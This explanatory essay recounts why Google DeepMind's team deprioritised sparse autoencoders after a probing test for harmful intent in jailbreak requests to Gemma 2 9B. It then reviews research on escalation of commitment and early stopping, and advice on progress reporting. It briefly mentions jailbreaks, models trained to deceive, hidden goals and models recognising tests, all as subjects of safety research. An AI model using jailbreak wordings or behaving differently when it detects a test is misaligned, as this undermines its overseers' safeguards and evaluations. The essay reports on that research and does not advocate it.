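Teams seldom explain publicly why they gave up a line of research, but Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind did. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and lowered their priority in March 2025, when it published the experiment behind the decision. Nine months later it published an account of what it thought it had done wrong.

A language model represents each word it reads as a list of thousands of numbers, and people can rarely tell what any one number means. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train to convert this list into a much longer one that is almost all zeros, and then to rebuild the original list from the few nonzero entries. Researchers call the entries in the longer list latents and hope each will stand for one recognisable concept, such as mentions of living rooms. If that worked, someone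 could see what a model was processing by reading the nonzero latents, and much other interpretability research would become easier.

### Better scores in 2024

Nobody has a list of the concepts a model uses, so the team couldn't check its latents against one. Instead it measured how accurately an autoencoder rebuilt the original numbers with a given number of active latents, and these scores improved. Senthooran Rajamanoharan, a member of the team, was first author of papers on two new designs, in May and July 2024.

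A perfect reconstruction would have been a major success, but it was never likely, and nobody knew what a smaller error showed about what autoencoders could do. In his December 2025 talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said he didn't think he had learned much in the first half of 2024. The team kept reaching activity milestones as it improved its designs, but it had no knowledge milestone that could have changed its plans.

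The team made progress once it asked what people could do with sparse autoencoders. It reasoned that if autoencoders were going to help with ambitious goals later, they should already make something possible that simpler methods didn't.

### The deciding test

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues wanted a task that had an objective score, mattered to people outside interpretability, and might give autoencoders an advantage. They chose to detect harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models.

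The usual tool for detecting harmful requests is a linear probe. Researchers collect harmful and harmless requests, record the model's activations for each, and fit one weight per activation so that the weighted sum is high for harmful requests and low for harmless ones. The probe takes little compute, but because it uses all the activations, it can pick up accidental differences between the two sets of examples. A probe built on an autoencoder can use just a few latents, so the team predicted that it would rely on real concepts, such as danger or violence, and work better on requests unlike those in its training data.

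The new requests contained unfamiliar jailbreaks, wordings that trick a model into answering requests it would normally refuse. The team trained its probes on 4,046 examples that included four jailbreaks, then tested them on 3,850 examples from other datasets with two different jailbreaks. The team also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking the model to repeat a dangerous request in capital letters. A request counted as harmful whether or not the model complied.

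Each score in the table is the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen harmful request above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Probe | Requests like those in training | New datasets and jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the model's own numbers | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| Linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction | About 0.002 lower | About 0.05 lower |
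| About 20 latents | Nearly perfect | Distinctly worse than the linear probe |
| A single latent | Much worse, and unable to fit the training examples | Below the linear probe |

The probes that used a few latents did worse on the new jailbreaks, while the linear probe did almost as well as before. The team had predicted the reverse. On the new requests, the linear probe ranks about one pair in 1,000 wrongly when applied to the model's own activations, but about one pair in 20 when applied to the autoencoder's reconstruction of them. The autoencoder was evidently discarding information that the probe needed, which may be one reason the latent probes did worse.

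The team suspected the comparison was unfair because its autoencoders had not learned from the model's own conversations. The team therefore trained some new autoencoders from scratch on chat data and gave existing ones extra training on it. Both approaches helped about equally, but the extra training closed only around half the gap.

The linear probe scored 0.999, which left an autoencoder practically no room to beat it. The team had partly allowed for this, since it would have counted a close score from a different method as a good sign. The informative result is therefore how far the autoencoders fell short, not that they failed to come first. A harder task, on which the linear probe scored perhaps 0.85, would have given them a fairer chance.

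The linear probe also benefited from an autoencoder, which had exposed a flaw in the datasets. When the team looked at which latents best separated the harmful examples from the harmless ones, one seemed to respond to question marks, and only the harmless dataset contained questions. The team cleaned up differences like this before the final comparison.

Smith and colleagues are also no longer sure that even a perfect autoencoder should have outperformed the other methods. Harmful intent may depend on the judgement of whoever labelled the data, and may not reduce to a few simple concepts. They called the results disheartening but not enough on their own to justify a change of direction.

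### More than a hundred other datasets

In a parallel and much broader study, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether adding autoencoder probes would help a researcher who already had five standard kinds of probe. For each of 113 datasets, they chose the method that did best on validation data and only then looked at its score on the test data, to guard against rewarding a method for a lucky result.

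With plenty of training data, the procedure chose an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. Autoencoders did not improve average performance when examples were scarce, when one class was rare, or when some labels were wrong. They also often did worse than a linear probe when the test data differed from the training data. One latent scored 0.99 at detecting the phrase "living room" in English prompts, but only 0.64 on French translations of those prompts.

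The study also shows how a weak baseline can keep researchers working on a technique. Researchers at Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for autoencoders on one dataset, using each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 datasets, and the autoencoders won 19.6% of the time against a probe that used only the end of the prompt. When the ordinary probes could use the whole prompt too, the figure fell to 8.7%.

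This evidence isn't independent of Google DeepMind's. Nanda was the senior author, Rajamanoharan advised, and the main results used Google DeepMind's autoencoders. Arthur Conmy, another author of the March post, had co-written a study in which autoencoders performed worse than simpler ways of removing dangerous knowledge from a model. But all three had worked on autoencoders and had good reason to hope the method would succeed, which makes their negative results more convincing.

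Smith and colleagues cited that study, Kantamneni's, and a third group's disappointing results on steering a model's behaviour. A rough calculation shows why several failures matter much more than one. Suppose the team began by thinking there was a 50% chance that autoencoders were a major advance, and that a major advance would beat the baselines on 40% of well-chosen tasks and a minor one on 5%. Failing to beat them on one task would lower the 50% to 39%, and failing on four would lower it to 14%. Since the studies shared people and autoencoders, the real effect would be somewhat smaller.

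### What the team stopped and what it kept

In March 2025 the team lowered the priority, for the time being, of what it called fundamental research on autoencoders, meaning work to understand and improve the technique itself. It kept autoencoders as a tool, especially for investigating puzzling behaviour and finding faults in datasets. The researchers said other people should still work on them, preferably on their known faults rather than on reconstruction scores, but guessed that the field as a whole had invested too much. They planned to study reasoning models and models deliberately trained to deceive, and to compare different versions of a model.

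So the team stopped one kind of work and kept the tool. It also said it might resume that work if it saw an especially important and tractable research direction, or significant progress on the technique's main problems. These conditions are reasonable but vague. The team could have used the harmful-intent test to set a more precise one, such as a 20-latent probe coming within 0.005 of the linear probe on the new jailbreaks.

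In its post, the team included results that it considered a poor fit for a paper, such as a way to train autoencoders with fewer of the uninterpretable latents that are active on a large share of all text. The team also made the useful and surprising discovery that linear probes, which take little compute, could detect harmful requests well.

### The wider change in December 2025

In December 2025 the Google DeepMind team extended the same reasoning from one technique to its whole aim. For years it had hoped to reverse-engineer neural networks almost completely. It now chooses safety problems suited to its skills, measures progress on proxy tasks, and tries the simplest methods first. It calls this approach pragmatic interpretability.

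The team changed direction partly because it was disappointed with sparse autoencoders, which still lose some of what they are supposed to represent. It saw no sign that this error would go away. It also saw an opportunity in recent models, which do things that earlier ones didn't, such as recognising tests, and so offer more to study. The team said it had made significant tactical errors in 2024 and would have progressed much faster with proxy tasks. It described reverse-engineering as one bet among several and did not ask everyone to abandon it, but it claimed that one more researcher would probably do more good by working pragmatically.

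Later evidence mostly supports the downgrade. For example, Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 using a pattern from two contrasting prompts, and autoencoders did not beat it. The team says that in 2024 it would have predicted an advantage for autoencoders. It also cites a counterexample by Nguyen and colleagues, in which autoencoders seemed better at detecting personal information, though not on English text alone.

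Autoencoders have worked well for finding things nobody was looking for. Researchers have used them to discover that models represent whether they can recall facts about a person or thing, and to help uncover a goal that other researchers had hidden in a model. Nanda now considers autoencoders good for generating hypotheses about an unfamiliar system, but worse than simpler tools for detecting or changing a concept the researcher can already name. The March decision was consistent with both conclusions.

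### The case against pragmatic interpretability

In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh argues that interpretability research can be judged by whether it reveals something real about how a model works or by whether it improves a chosen measure, such as how often a monitor catches deception. A method can do well by one standard and badly by the other. Working with a model's internals takes extra effort, but the pragmatic approach compares it with black-box methods that avoid this effort. Yogesh expects that only research that beats the baseline will survive, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model, and that people will eventually recognise only better scores as progress.

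Yogesh's example is a recent technique in which one language model describes another's internal activity in words. Its developers warn that a description may include things that aren't there, and that they can't trace the description to the part of the activity that produced it. Yogesh concludes that such a method may fail on both scoreboards, and that researchers should commit to one.

The autoencoder case fits this argument only partly, because the linear probe that beat the autoencoders also uses the model's internals and so is not a black-box method. However, the probe explains very little. It finds a pattern that correlates with harmful intent but doesn't break that pattern into concepts. The researchers learned something true about their data from the autoencoder, which a team that looked only at the scores would have missed.

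The December post already gave a partial answer, that a proxy task can test understanding. Researchers can check a prediction, or they can give a model a hidden goal and see whether colleagues who don't know the goal can find it. This works for explanations that predict something soon, but is much less useful for basic research that may take years to produce a prediction.

One commenter on the post thought this whole style of reasoning was a mistake. The commenter argued that important discoveries usually come from open-ended curiosity, and that hardly anyone could have given a theory of change for them in advance. Newton could not have said how mechanics would change the world, especially if he had considered only plans that would pay off within ten years. The commenter worried that much of AI safety no longer tries to solve the problem, and wanted more work that could reveal something fundamental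 about intelligence and that researchers would know in advance to be sound. After some pushback, the commenter clarified that pragmatic interpretability was not a central example of what they were criticizing.

Rohin Shah, who co-wrote the March post, replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work, and that methods such as monitoring a model's written reasoning could make the difference between catastrophe and safety. Another respondent, who appears to be Nanda, agreed. This respondent doesn't expect anything to "solve" alignment but thinks incremental approaches can greatly reduce the risk, and doesn't know whether a search for a new paradigm might achieve more or waste a great deal of time. The team also concedes that it is, strictly speaking, giving up on complete reverse-engineering, though not on making advanced AI go well.

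*In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025), presented at an interpretability workshop, made a related case. The original version contrasted Venetian glassmakers, who put lenses to practical use in spectacles, with Galileo, who pointed a telescope at the sky for no practical reason and found the moons of Jupiter. A reader objected that Galileo had been struggling with the great questions of his time and looked up because he hoped to learn something about them. Bau agreed and revised the text. The corrected story is a better argument for curiosity, but it is also closer to Google DeepMind's position, since Galileo had a question that his observations could help answer.

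Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI writing in a personal capacity, gives the most detailed defence of the old aim. Gao (2025) argues in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that people who understand why a safety method works have a better chance of knowing when it will stop working, which matters because future AI may be very different from today's. He also argues that ambitious work does provide feedback, because researchers can identify the parts of a model they believe produce a behaviour, disable everything else, and measure how much of the behaviour remains. In 2022, explaining one simple behaviour took more than two dozen attention heads, components with 64 channels each. Gao's group now explains behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, though in models it trained to be easy to interpret.

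Gao and Google DeepMind therefore agree that researchers need measurements, but Gao would measure how complete and faithful an explanation is, while Google DeepMind would measure what it lets people do. Gao admits that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures available, so researchers have to use weaker ones. This seems uncomfortably close to the Google DeepMind team's position in 2024, when its scores improved but nobody knew how much the improvement mattered. A commenter on Gao's post added that no human could hold all the detail of a large model in mind, and that anyone who settles for less is not clearly more ambitious than the pragmatists.

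Even so, the same commenter wanted most of the ambitious research to continue. One team stopping does the field little harm while others carry on, but the critics have a much stronger case if every team follows Google DeepMind.

A commenter who had left interpretability out of a list of open safety problems in 2021 had a different complaint. They thought the outcome was entirely foreseeable and that the approach had dominated for too long.

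### Whether a written criterion would have helped

Suppose the team had written this in January 2024:

> On 30 June we will stop trying to improve autoencoders unless a probe with at most 20 latents matches a linear probe on unfamiliar data in at least one of three tasks we choose now. Someone outside the team will check the scores.

It would probably have failed. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight autoencoder designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, and found that the newer ones were slightly better for probing, but not by a statistically significant margin. The designs available in early 2024 would therefore probably have lost too, and the team would have learned this about nine months sooner. This inference rests on newly trained copies of the old designs in a single small model, so it is far from certain.

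A criterion based on reconstruction scores would not have stopped the project, since the team kept improving them. The number of tasks also matters, because after a single loss in June 2024 the team could reasonably have said that the technique was young and the task unsuitable, as it partly did in 2025.

Stopping all work on autoencoders that June would probably have been a mistake. Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of autoencoders, uses the design from July 2024. Both the harmful-intent test and the main results of Kantamneni's study relied on that collection, so applying the criterion might have prevented some of the work that later showed the technique's limits. It might also have discouraged people from using autoencoders to explore, which they turned out to be good for. A better criterion would have ended only the pursuit of higher reconstruction scores and let the team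 finish tools that other researchers needed.

The nine months would also have been less useful in 2024 than they would be now. The team stopped working on autoencoders partly to study reasoning models and behaviour such as test awareness, which Nanda says researchers could not study properly even a year before his talk. In June 2024 its next-best project would probably have been another interpretability technique whose promise was just as untested.

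## What other research fields show about checkpoints and early stopping

Researchers at Google DeepMind and Redwood think they stopped some projects too late. Psychologists have studied this kind of persistence in experiments since the 1970s, and some funders and companies have tried to prevent it by ending weak projects sooner. Other evidence suggests that scientists do better work when their funder tolerates early failure.

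### Experiments on persistence

Annie Duke's advice on kill criteria draws partly on the work of Barry Staw. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, Staw (1976) had 240 business students play an executive who invests a company's money. Some chose which of two product lines would get $10 million, while others read that somebody else had chosen. They all learned how both lines had done over the next five years, then divided another $20 million between the two lines. The students gave much more to a failing line if they had picked it themselves, a pattern known as escalation of commitment.

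Later studies only partly support this finding. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers repeated the exercise with 365 Polish speakers (Economics and Business Review, 2021). Their participants gave more to whichever line was doing well, no matter who had chosen it. The sample gave the study an 80% chance of detecting a fairly small effect. However, Staw had asked the students who chose a line to justify their choice, and the replication left this out. Researchers regularly justify their projects in proposals and progress reports, so Staw's version may be closer to their situation.

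The preregistered study *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support for Staw. In *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, Martens and Orzen (2021) used experimental economics methods and found that participants' reactions to bad news depended on whether it came with a financial loss and whether they had made the original investment.

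Escalation is closely related to the sunk cost effect, a greater tendency to continue once you have spent money, time or effort that you can't recover. Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, asked 48 students to imagine running an airline whose $10 million project to build a radar-proof plane was 90% complete. A competitor had just launched a better plane, but 41 of the 48 would still have spent the last 10% of the budget. Only 10 of 60 other students would have spent $1 million to start such a project.

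The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the first group could get a $10 million plane for another $1 million. Arkes and Blumer also tried a version in which the new plane would cost $10 million, and again 10 of 60 agreed, but they didn't offer the first group's deal to anyone without a sunk cost. Finishing a project can be right even if it was never worth starting, as the arithmetic of pilots showed.

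In a field experiment, a university theatre randomly gave some season-ticket buyers a discount. Over the first five plays, people who had paid full price used an average of 4.1 tickets, and people with a discount used 3.3. The difference was no longer significant in the second half of the season, and even the first-half evidence was weak because the study had only 54 buyers.

Learning about sunk costs didn't help students ignore them. Arkes and Blumer asked students to choose between two ski trips they had already paid for, a $100 trip and a $50 trip they expected to enjoy more. About a third chose the $100 trip, whether or not they had studied economics or learned about sunk costs that term. More than half of an earlier sample had chosen it, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

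In *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect* (2020), Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell had people earn a lottery through real work, then offered to swap it for a clearly better one. Only 23% kept the worse lottery, and about a third of that effect came from people's general attachment to things they own. The sunk cost effect may also be weaker for researchers, who mostly spend time rather than money. *Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money* (2023), a replication study with 821 participants, again found in its first experiment that people treat time they have spent differently from money.

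### Conditions that reduce escalation

Clear feedback seems to help people avoid putting more money into a failing project. In a laboratory study by Hantula and DeNicolis Bragger (1999), people repeatedly decided how much to spend on marketing a software product. When results turned bad, those who had received ambiguous feedback earlier increased their spending, and those who had received clear feedback did not. This is a good reason to set a baseline before a project starts. In other laboratory work, people escalated less when they had set in advance a minimum target below which they would change policy. This work is the closest to a direct test of kill criteria, but nobody has run such a test with research teams.

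Letting somebody else decide whether to stop helps less than one might hope. When Arkes and Blumer described the plane as another company's project, 37 of 58 students (64%) still wanted to finish it, compared with 85% when it was their own company's. A similar change to the ski question made no difference. Dunegan, Barton and Duchon, in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions for the Management*, studied a working organization and found conditional support for separating the person who starts a project from the person who reviews it. People are also reluctant to waste what others have invested. Olivola (2018) ran eight experiments with 6,076 participants and found that people were more willing to keep eating a bland cake if somebody else had put time and money into it. An outside mentor may therefore be reluctant to waste a team's effort, even with no stake in the result.

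### Organizations that stop early

Most public funders rarely intervene in a project after awarding the grant, but ARPA-E, a US government agency that funds risky energy research, lets its staff end, shrink or expand a project. The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) lists active project management as one of the agency's three defining features. According to Physics Today's *ARPA–E can’t reach the promised land alone*, a manager can quickly end a project that fails to progress.

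*Know when to fold 'em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) draws on the agency's internal data to study how staff use these powers. Staff often changed projects, especially their timelines, and reacted more strongly to poor performance than to good. Projects that staff had shortened or cut produced fewer short-term results than projects that ended up a similar size without a cut. This suggests staff were cutting the weaker projects, but the cuts themselves may also have done damage. The data can't separate these explanations, because staff didn't choose which projects to cut at random. The data also can't show what the abandoned projects would have found.

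The drug company AstraZeneca reviewed its 2005–2010 projects and then adopted the 5R framework. Teams have to show that a drug has the right target, tissue, safety, patients and commercial potential. The company also moved away from rewarding teams for the number of drugs they put forward. In *Impact of a five-dimensional framework on R&D productivity at AstraZeneca* (2018), Morgan and colleagues report that the share of candidate drugs that made it through the final phase of human trials rose from 4% in 2005–2010 to 19% in 2012–2016.

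That is a large improvement, but the company was assessing itself and had no comparison group. A success rate also can't show how many good drugs a company rejected. Suppose a company has 100 candidates, of which four would succeed if all were tested. If it rejects 79 of the failures early, its success rate is 19% (4 ÷ 21). If it rejects 83 of the failures and one of the good drugs, its success rate is still 19% (3 ÷ 16), but it ends up with three drugs instead of four. Early stopping saves a great deal of money in both cases because late trials are so expensive.

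### The evidence for patience

The best-known evidence for patience comes from *Incentives and Creativity* (2011) by Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso. The paper compares 73 life scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private charity, with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes who did not have HHMI's support and relied mainly on the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). HHMI funds a person for five years at a time, lets them change direction, and is lenient at the first review. NIH grants usually support a defined project for a shorter period, and renewal depends heavily on results.

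The study compared each scientist's work before and after the HHMI appointments, weighting the two groups to make them comparable. It estimates that HHMI funding increased a scientist's output of papers by 39%, and output of papers among the most-cited 1% by 96%. HHMI scientists also published about 35% more papers that were cited less than their least-cited earlier work, as you would expect if they were taking more risks. But HHMI did not choose scientists at random, and it gives them more money and prestige, so the study can't show how much of the difference came from tolerating failure.

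Manso's *Motivating Innovation* (2011) had already modeled why such tolerance might work. A researcher works for two periods and can use a familiar method or try a new one. The new method is less likely to succeed at first, but if it succeeds, it is the better choice for the second period. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the familiar method works 60% of the time, while the new one has a 45% chance of being one that always works and otherwise never works.

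| Average number of successes over two periods | Familiar method throughout | New method first |
|---|---|---|
| The researcher keeps the job after a failure | 1.20 | 1.23 |
| The researcher loses the job after a first failure | 0.96 | 0.90 |

A researcher with a secure job does slightly better by trying the new method (0.45 × 2 + 0.55 × 0.6 = 1.23). One who would be out of work after a failure does better to stay with the familiar method, so the employer never learns whether the new one works. Paying for early success also encourages researchers to stay with the familiar method, because it is more likely to succeed in the first period. Manso therefore concludes that an employer who wants exploration should tolerate early failure and reward later success.

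Ederer and Manso's *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (2013) reports a laboratory experiment in which people ran a simulated lemonade stand. Participants explored more, and were more likely to find a new and better strategy, when their pay depended only on the later rounds. The threat of early dismissal made them explore less. The experiment was controlled, but a lemonade stand gives much faster and clearer feedback than most research does.

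### How both can be right

HHMI is patient with its scientists and lets them drop an idea whenever they like, which is harder to do with a grant for a particular project. ARPA-E and AstraZeneca, by contrast, stop projects. A funder could combine these approaches by guaranteeing a researcher's salary for five years and expecting them to abandon most of their ideas within weeks.

In Manso's model, trying the new method is worthwhile only because the researcher stops early and goes back to the familiar one if it fails. If the researcher had to use the new method in both periods, the average would fall from 1.23 successes to 0.90, below the 1.20 from never trying it.

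When a project stops, a scientist at a drug company can often move to another drug, but a team that loses its grant may have no money for its next idea. Stopping can also damage people's reputations. *Staying the course* (Dorison, Umphres and Lerner, 2021) reports three preregistered experiments with 3,888 participants. Observers rated people who escalated their commitment as more trustworthy and entrusted them with 29% more money. Some persistence that looks irrational in a laboratory may therefore be sensible for the person who persists, even if it wastes the funder's money.

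Early stopping also needs a good early signal. A drug that damages the liver in its first trial is unlikely to succeed later, and energy researchers can often measure progress by cost or efficiency. An unusual idea in basic biology is much harder to judge after a year. Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues argue that ARPA-style management suits research with a definite mission, on technologies at an early stage of improvement, in fields that don't develop new ideas efficiently. Azoulay also led the HHMI study, and Goldstein and Kearney helped write the later analysis, so researchers on both sides of the evidence seem to agree that neither approach works everywhere.

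### Applying this to alignment research

None of these studies involved AI safety teams, so they apply here only by analogy. Many experiments on language models are cheap, which mostly favours stopping early. A team that drops one approach can test another within days, and it can usually return to the old one later, as the emergent misalignment researchers did. But the team also saves much less by stopping than a drug company that avoids a large trial, so it should do one more overnight run if that would answer the question. An elaborate review process like AstraZeneca's would probably take a three-person team more time than it saved.

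Models change so quickly that committing to one method for years is risky, because the model a team started with may be obsolete before the team finishes. Negative results are also less permanent. A method that fails on today's models may work on next year's, so pausing an approach is often better than stopping it for good. Long-term support for people still makes sense, because they can apply what they have learned to the next model.

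The lack of an agreed measure of success is harder to deal with. Weak early signals lead managers to stop more good projects by mistake, which is an argument for patience. But in Hantula and DeNicolis Bragger's experiment, people increased their commitment after ambiguous feedback, so weak signals also make researchers likely to continue for too long. If a project has a fair baseline, as Google DeepMind's probes did, the team can use the result to decide whether to continue. If it doesn't, a time limit is safer than an arbitrary score, and Google DeepMind's two-week limit is a reasonable example.

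Alignment research can probably learn most from the evidence on who bears the loss when a project is stopped. Many junior researchers have a place for only a few months and need a paper to get their next job, which puts them close to the bottom row of the table. They have good reason to choose low-risk questions and keep quiet about early signs of failure. A programme that wants them to stop weak projects early has to limit the harm to their careers, for instance by giving a clear write-up of a failed approach the same weight as a positive result when it decides whom to fund next.

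## Tracking and reporting progress

A team can stop a weak project early only if somebody notices the weakness and mentions it. Tracking progress means recording what a project has done and found, and comparing that record with the plan. A progress report is the part of the record the team shows to someone else.

Researchers use the record to decide what to do next, so they need every failed run and half-formed suspicion. Supervisors use it to catch mistakes early enough to step in, so they need recent results, the plan for the next few days and anything blocking the researcher. Managers and funders use it to judge whether the project is delivering what they funded and whether to keep funding it.

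A researcher and a supervisor can usually share one document, because both know the background and can argue about a doubtful number at the next meeting. A funder reading the same document may treat that number as a finding, or conclude from a week of failed runs that the project is failing.

### Daily posts and weekly meetings

In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, Perez lists his default rules for projects he supervises outside Anthropic. He wrote them mainly for junior researchers. Each project has its own Slack channel for all messages about it. After each full day of work, the researcher posts what they last worked on and how it went, what they will do next, and what is blocking them, including doubts as well as technical obstacles. Perez skims the posts but doesn't promise to reply, and he sometimes takes up to a week to do so.

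Suppose a researcher makes a mistake at a random moment in a five-day week. If the supervisor hears about it only at the weekly meeting, the mistake lasts 2.5 working days on average. If the supervisor reads a progress post every evening, it lasts half a day. Posts that take ten minutes each use ten hours over a twelve-week project, which is less than the two working days saved on average by catching one such mistake. A supervisor who reads the posts only once a week doesn't save the researcher any time, though teammates may still notice the problem.

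Perez wants each post to include the full context of an experiment. He supervises many projects and forgets the details, and one or two missing facts can make a result impossible to interpret. He may then not see the researcher's clarification for 12 hours or more.

For the weekly meeting, he asks for slides with plots and tables, a ranked list of proposed next steps, a list of questions, and a rough time estimate for each point. The most important points should come first, because groups tend to spend too long on whatever they discuss early. He wants the ranked list even from researchers who are unsure what to do next, because the others at the meeting know the project less well and find it easier to rank suggestions than to think of them.

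Perez also asks everyone to book a private talk every four weeks, even if they have nothing to discuss. People may use it to raise problems they wouldn't mention in a group, such as trouble with a collaborator or with Perez. He says most people book too few meetings. One of his fellows agreed in a comment, adding that Perez's collaborators underestimate how much it helps to tell him more than seems necessary. Perez and the fellow work together, and neither compares the results with those of a team that reports less often.

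John Hughes, an independent researcher who works with Perez, describes similar habits. In *Tips and Code for Empirical Research Workflows* (January 2025), he and Perez recommend adding a short daily meeting with close collaborators, which they call essential for working on the right things and finishing on time. Nanda commented that not all of their advice carries over to interpretability, where experiments are often a few minutes or even seconds apart. An interpretability researcher might run 50 experiments between two daily posts and would have to choose which to mention.

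### Logs, tables and highlights

Newer messages in the channel soon push a daily post out of view, so researchers also need a record they can search months later. Perez often starts a document when he begins running experiments and adds plots and observations as results come in.

Hughes and Perez describe a shared table with one row per experiment, giving its name, tags, the people involved, the date of the last update and whether it has finished. Each row opens a page for figures and rough thoughts. The page can be messy as long as close collaborators can follow it. The team puts the code in a dated folder and numbers the scripts in the order it ran them, so that it can repeat the original experiment if a reviewer asks for a variation months later.

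Before starting an experiment, Hughes and Perez ask themselves what result they expect and whether learning it would be useful. A team could add that prediction to the table. This would take a minute, and after 50 experiments a researcher would know how often their predictions were right.

Nanda recommends keeping a separate highlights document for particularly interesting results, because it makes connections between them easier to spot. The document is a poor record of how often something happens, so a researcher who saves one hostile answer out of 200 should also note the total.

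Some researchers publish their logs. Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, started one so that other people could comment on his process or compare it with their own. In one project, he studied how KataGo, a program that plays Go, plans its moves. He altered its network in a way that made it choose almost the worst possible move by its own evaluation, which looked promising. But he suspected that the network was doing something trivial, so he adapted some code to display the moves and found that it was just playing in one of two corners.

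By then Kwa had worked on the project for about 14 days, and he wrote that he wished he had checked earlier. He couldn't have spotted the problem from the score, because the moves really were terrible. A supervisor who had seen ten of them on a slide in the first week would probably have asked about the corners. The project survived because he could forbid moves near the edge of the board in the next training run.

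The log is also useful as a record of estimates. Kwa put that project aside and allowed two days for a basic version of another algorithm. He reported in his next entry that he had finished it in two days.

### An example of a weekly update

This is what the team studying test awareness might send its mentor on the Friday of week 3. The numbers are invented.

> We tested whether the word counter can sort the transcripts on its own, and agreed to stop if it got 90% or more right. It got 152 of 200 new transcripts right (76%, margin of error 6 points; we had guessed 70%), so we're carrying on. In a first look, the model got 44 of 50 right (88%, margin of error 9 points) with the only prompt we've tried. In 15 of the 22 ordinary conversations it got right, the user's first message starts with a small letter, which never happens in the safety tests, so the model may just be spotting that. We'll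 first capitalise every first message and rerun both the word counter and the model (half a day, $20), then run the model on all 200 transcripts (overnight, $80), and finally collect the last 100 transcripts, taking the ordinary ones from a second source (four days). We're blocked on that last step because we asked the second source for access on Tuesday and haven't heard back. Do you know anyone there? Also, if the gap between the model and the word counter ends up between 4 and 10 points, should we collect more transcripts or claim less? We've spent $410 of $5,000.

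The update begins with the question and the kill criterion, so the mentor can check the decision to continue without looking anything up. It gives the counts behind the percentages. The word counter did slightly better than the team's guess of 70%, which leaves the model less room to beat it.

The worry is probably the most valuable part. The team found the problem by reading transcripts, and a plot of the scores would not have shown it. The worry also explains the order of the next steps. If the gap disappears once every message starts with a capital letter, an overnight run on the original transcripts would have wasted $80 and a day.

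The mentor can act on the blocker with one email. By answering the last question, the team decides in advance what it will do if the result is inconclusive.

The update leaves out how many hours everyone worked and how many papers they read. The mentor can't do much with either figure unless the project is going unusually slowly.

### Reports to funders

Suppose the team's grant funder asks for a report that same Friday. The team could copy three true statements from its records.

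| Statement | What the funder may conclude | What the mentor knows |
|---|---|---|
| We have collected 300 transcripts, as planned | The project is on schedule | The team may have to replace many of the ordinary conversations |
| The model scores 88% and the word counter 76% | The team has shown its ten-point gap | The 12-point gap has a margin of error of about 11 points, and the model may be relying on small letters |
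| We have spent 8% of the computing budget | The project is cheap | The main experiments haven't started |

Nobody has lied, but the funder now has a much more favourable impression of the project than the mentor does. Sending the funder the whole weekly update would correct this only if the funder had time to read it. The UK AI Security Institute announced 60 projects at once under its alignment scheme. A funder that asked each of that many projects for ten pages a quarter would receive 2,400 pages a year.

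A better report would repeat the claim in its original wording, say how likely the team now thinks it is to be true, list any changes to the scope with the reasons, and give the date of the next decision. For this project, that takes four sentences:

> We claimed that the model would sort transcripts correctly at least ten percentage points more often than a word counter. Early results are compatible with this, but we have found a flaw in the data that could explain them. We now think the claim is about as likely to be false as true. The scope has not changed. We will decide on the first day of week 5 whether to continue.

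The original wording matters, as it does for Anthropic's safety goals, because a team can otherwise adjust its claim to whatever it found.

Teams may still hesitate to send a report this frank. If a funder reacts more strongly to poor performance than to good, as ARPA-E's staff did, a team has a reason to hold back bad news until the next report. Funders can weaken that incentive by letting a team spend the rest of its grant on a new question if the first one fails.

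A funder who asks for access to the team's channel instead is probably making a mistake. Researchers who know a funder is reading will start writing for the funder and leave out the doubts their supervisor most needs to see.

### Updates for the public

A few research teams also publish results that are too small or uncertain for a paper. Anthropic's interpretability team began doing this with *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, and asked readers to treat the contents like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. Some items were early work on larger projects, and others were minor points that the team did not expect to write a paper about.

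In one item, the team reported that it had tried several quick experiments on superposition, the way a model seems to represent more concepts than it has neurons. The results were interesting but inconclusive, and the team decided from them that it needed a larger, more systematic effort. It planned to use dictionary learning, the family of techniques that includes sparse autoencoders. Other groups therefore knew about the change of direction, and the reason for it, more than four months before the first paper from this work came out in October.

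In September 2025, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) described the series as monthly. RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread* lists 19 updates between May 2023 and June 2026, an average of one every two months. Eight appeared in 2024 and seven in 2025, but only two in the first half of 2026. The team isn't necessarily sharing less, because it also publishes other preliminary notes separately. Skipping an update when there is nothing to report also saves time for both the team and its readers.

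The updates include mixed results. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) presented a fellowship project that trained a sparse autoencoder on a model's average activity over a whole message, instead of on each word or part of a word, to give people far fewer latents to read. When another model had to use the latents to pick out a message from a set of ten, it succeeded 74% of the time with these and 95% with the usual kind. But the judging model preferred the new latents 77% of the time as a complete description of the message.

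Google DeepMind copied the format in spring 2024 and credited Anthropic with the idea. Its first update combined small investigations, replications and negative results. The team tried to state its confidence in each and expected to be wrong about at least some of them. One item tested a trick from Anthropic's January update for reviving latents that had stopped responding to anything. The team found that the trick worked less well than an older method, improved it until the two were about equal, and still saw no compelling reason to switch. It also tried some suggestions from Anthropic's February update and adopted one. None of this work would have made a paper, but sharing it could save another group a few weeks.

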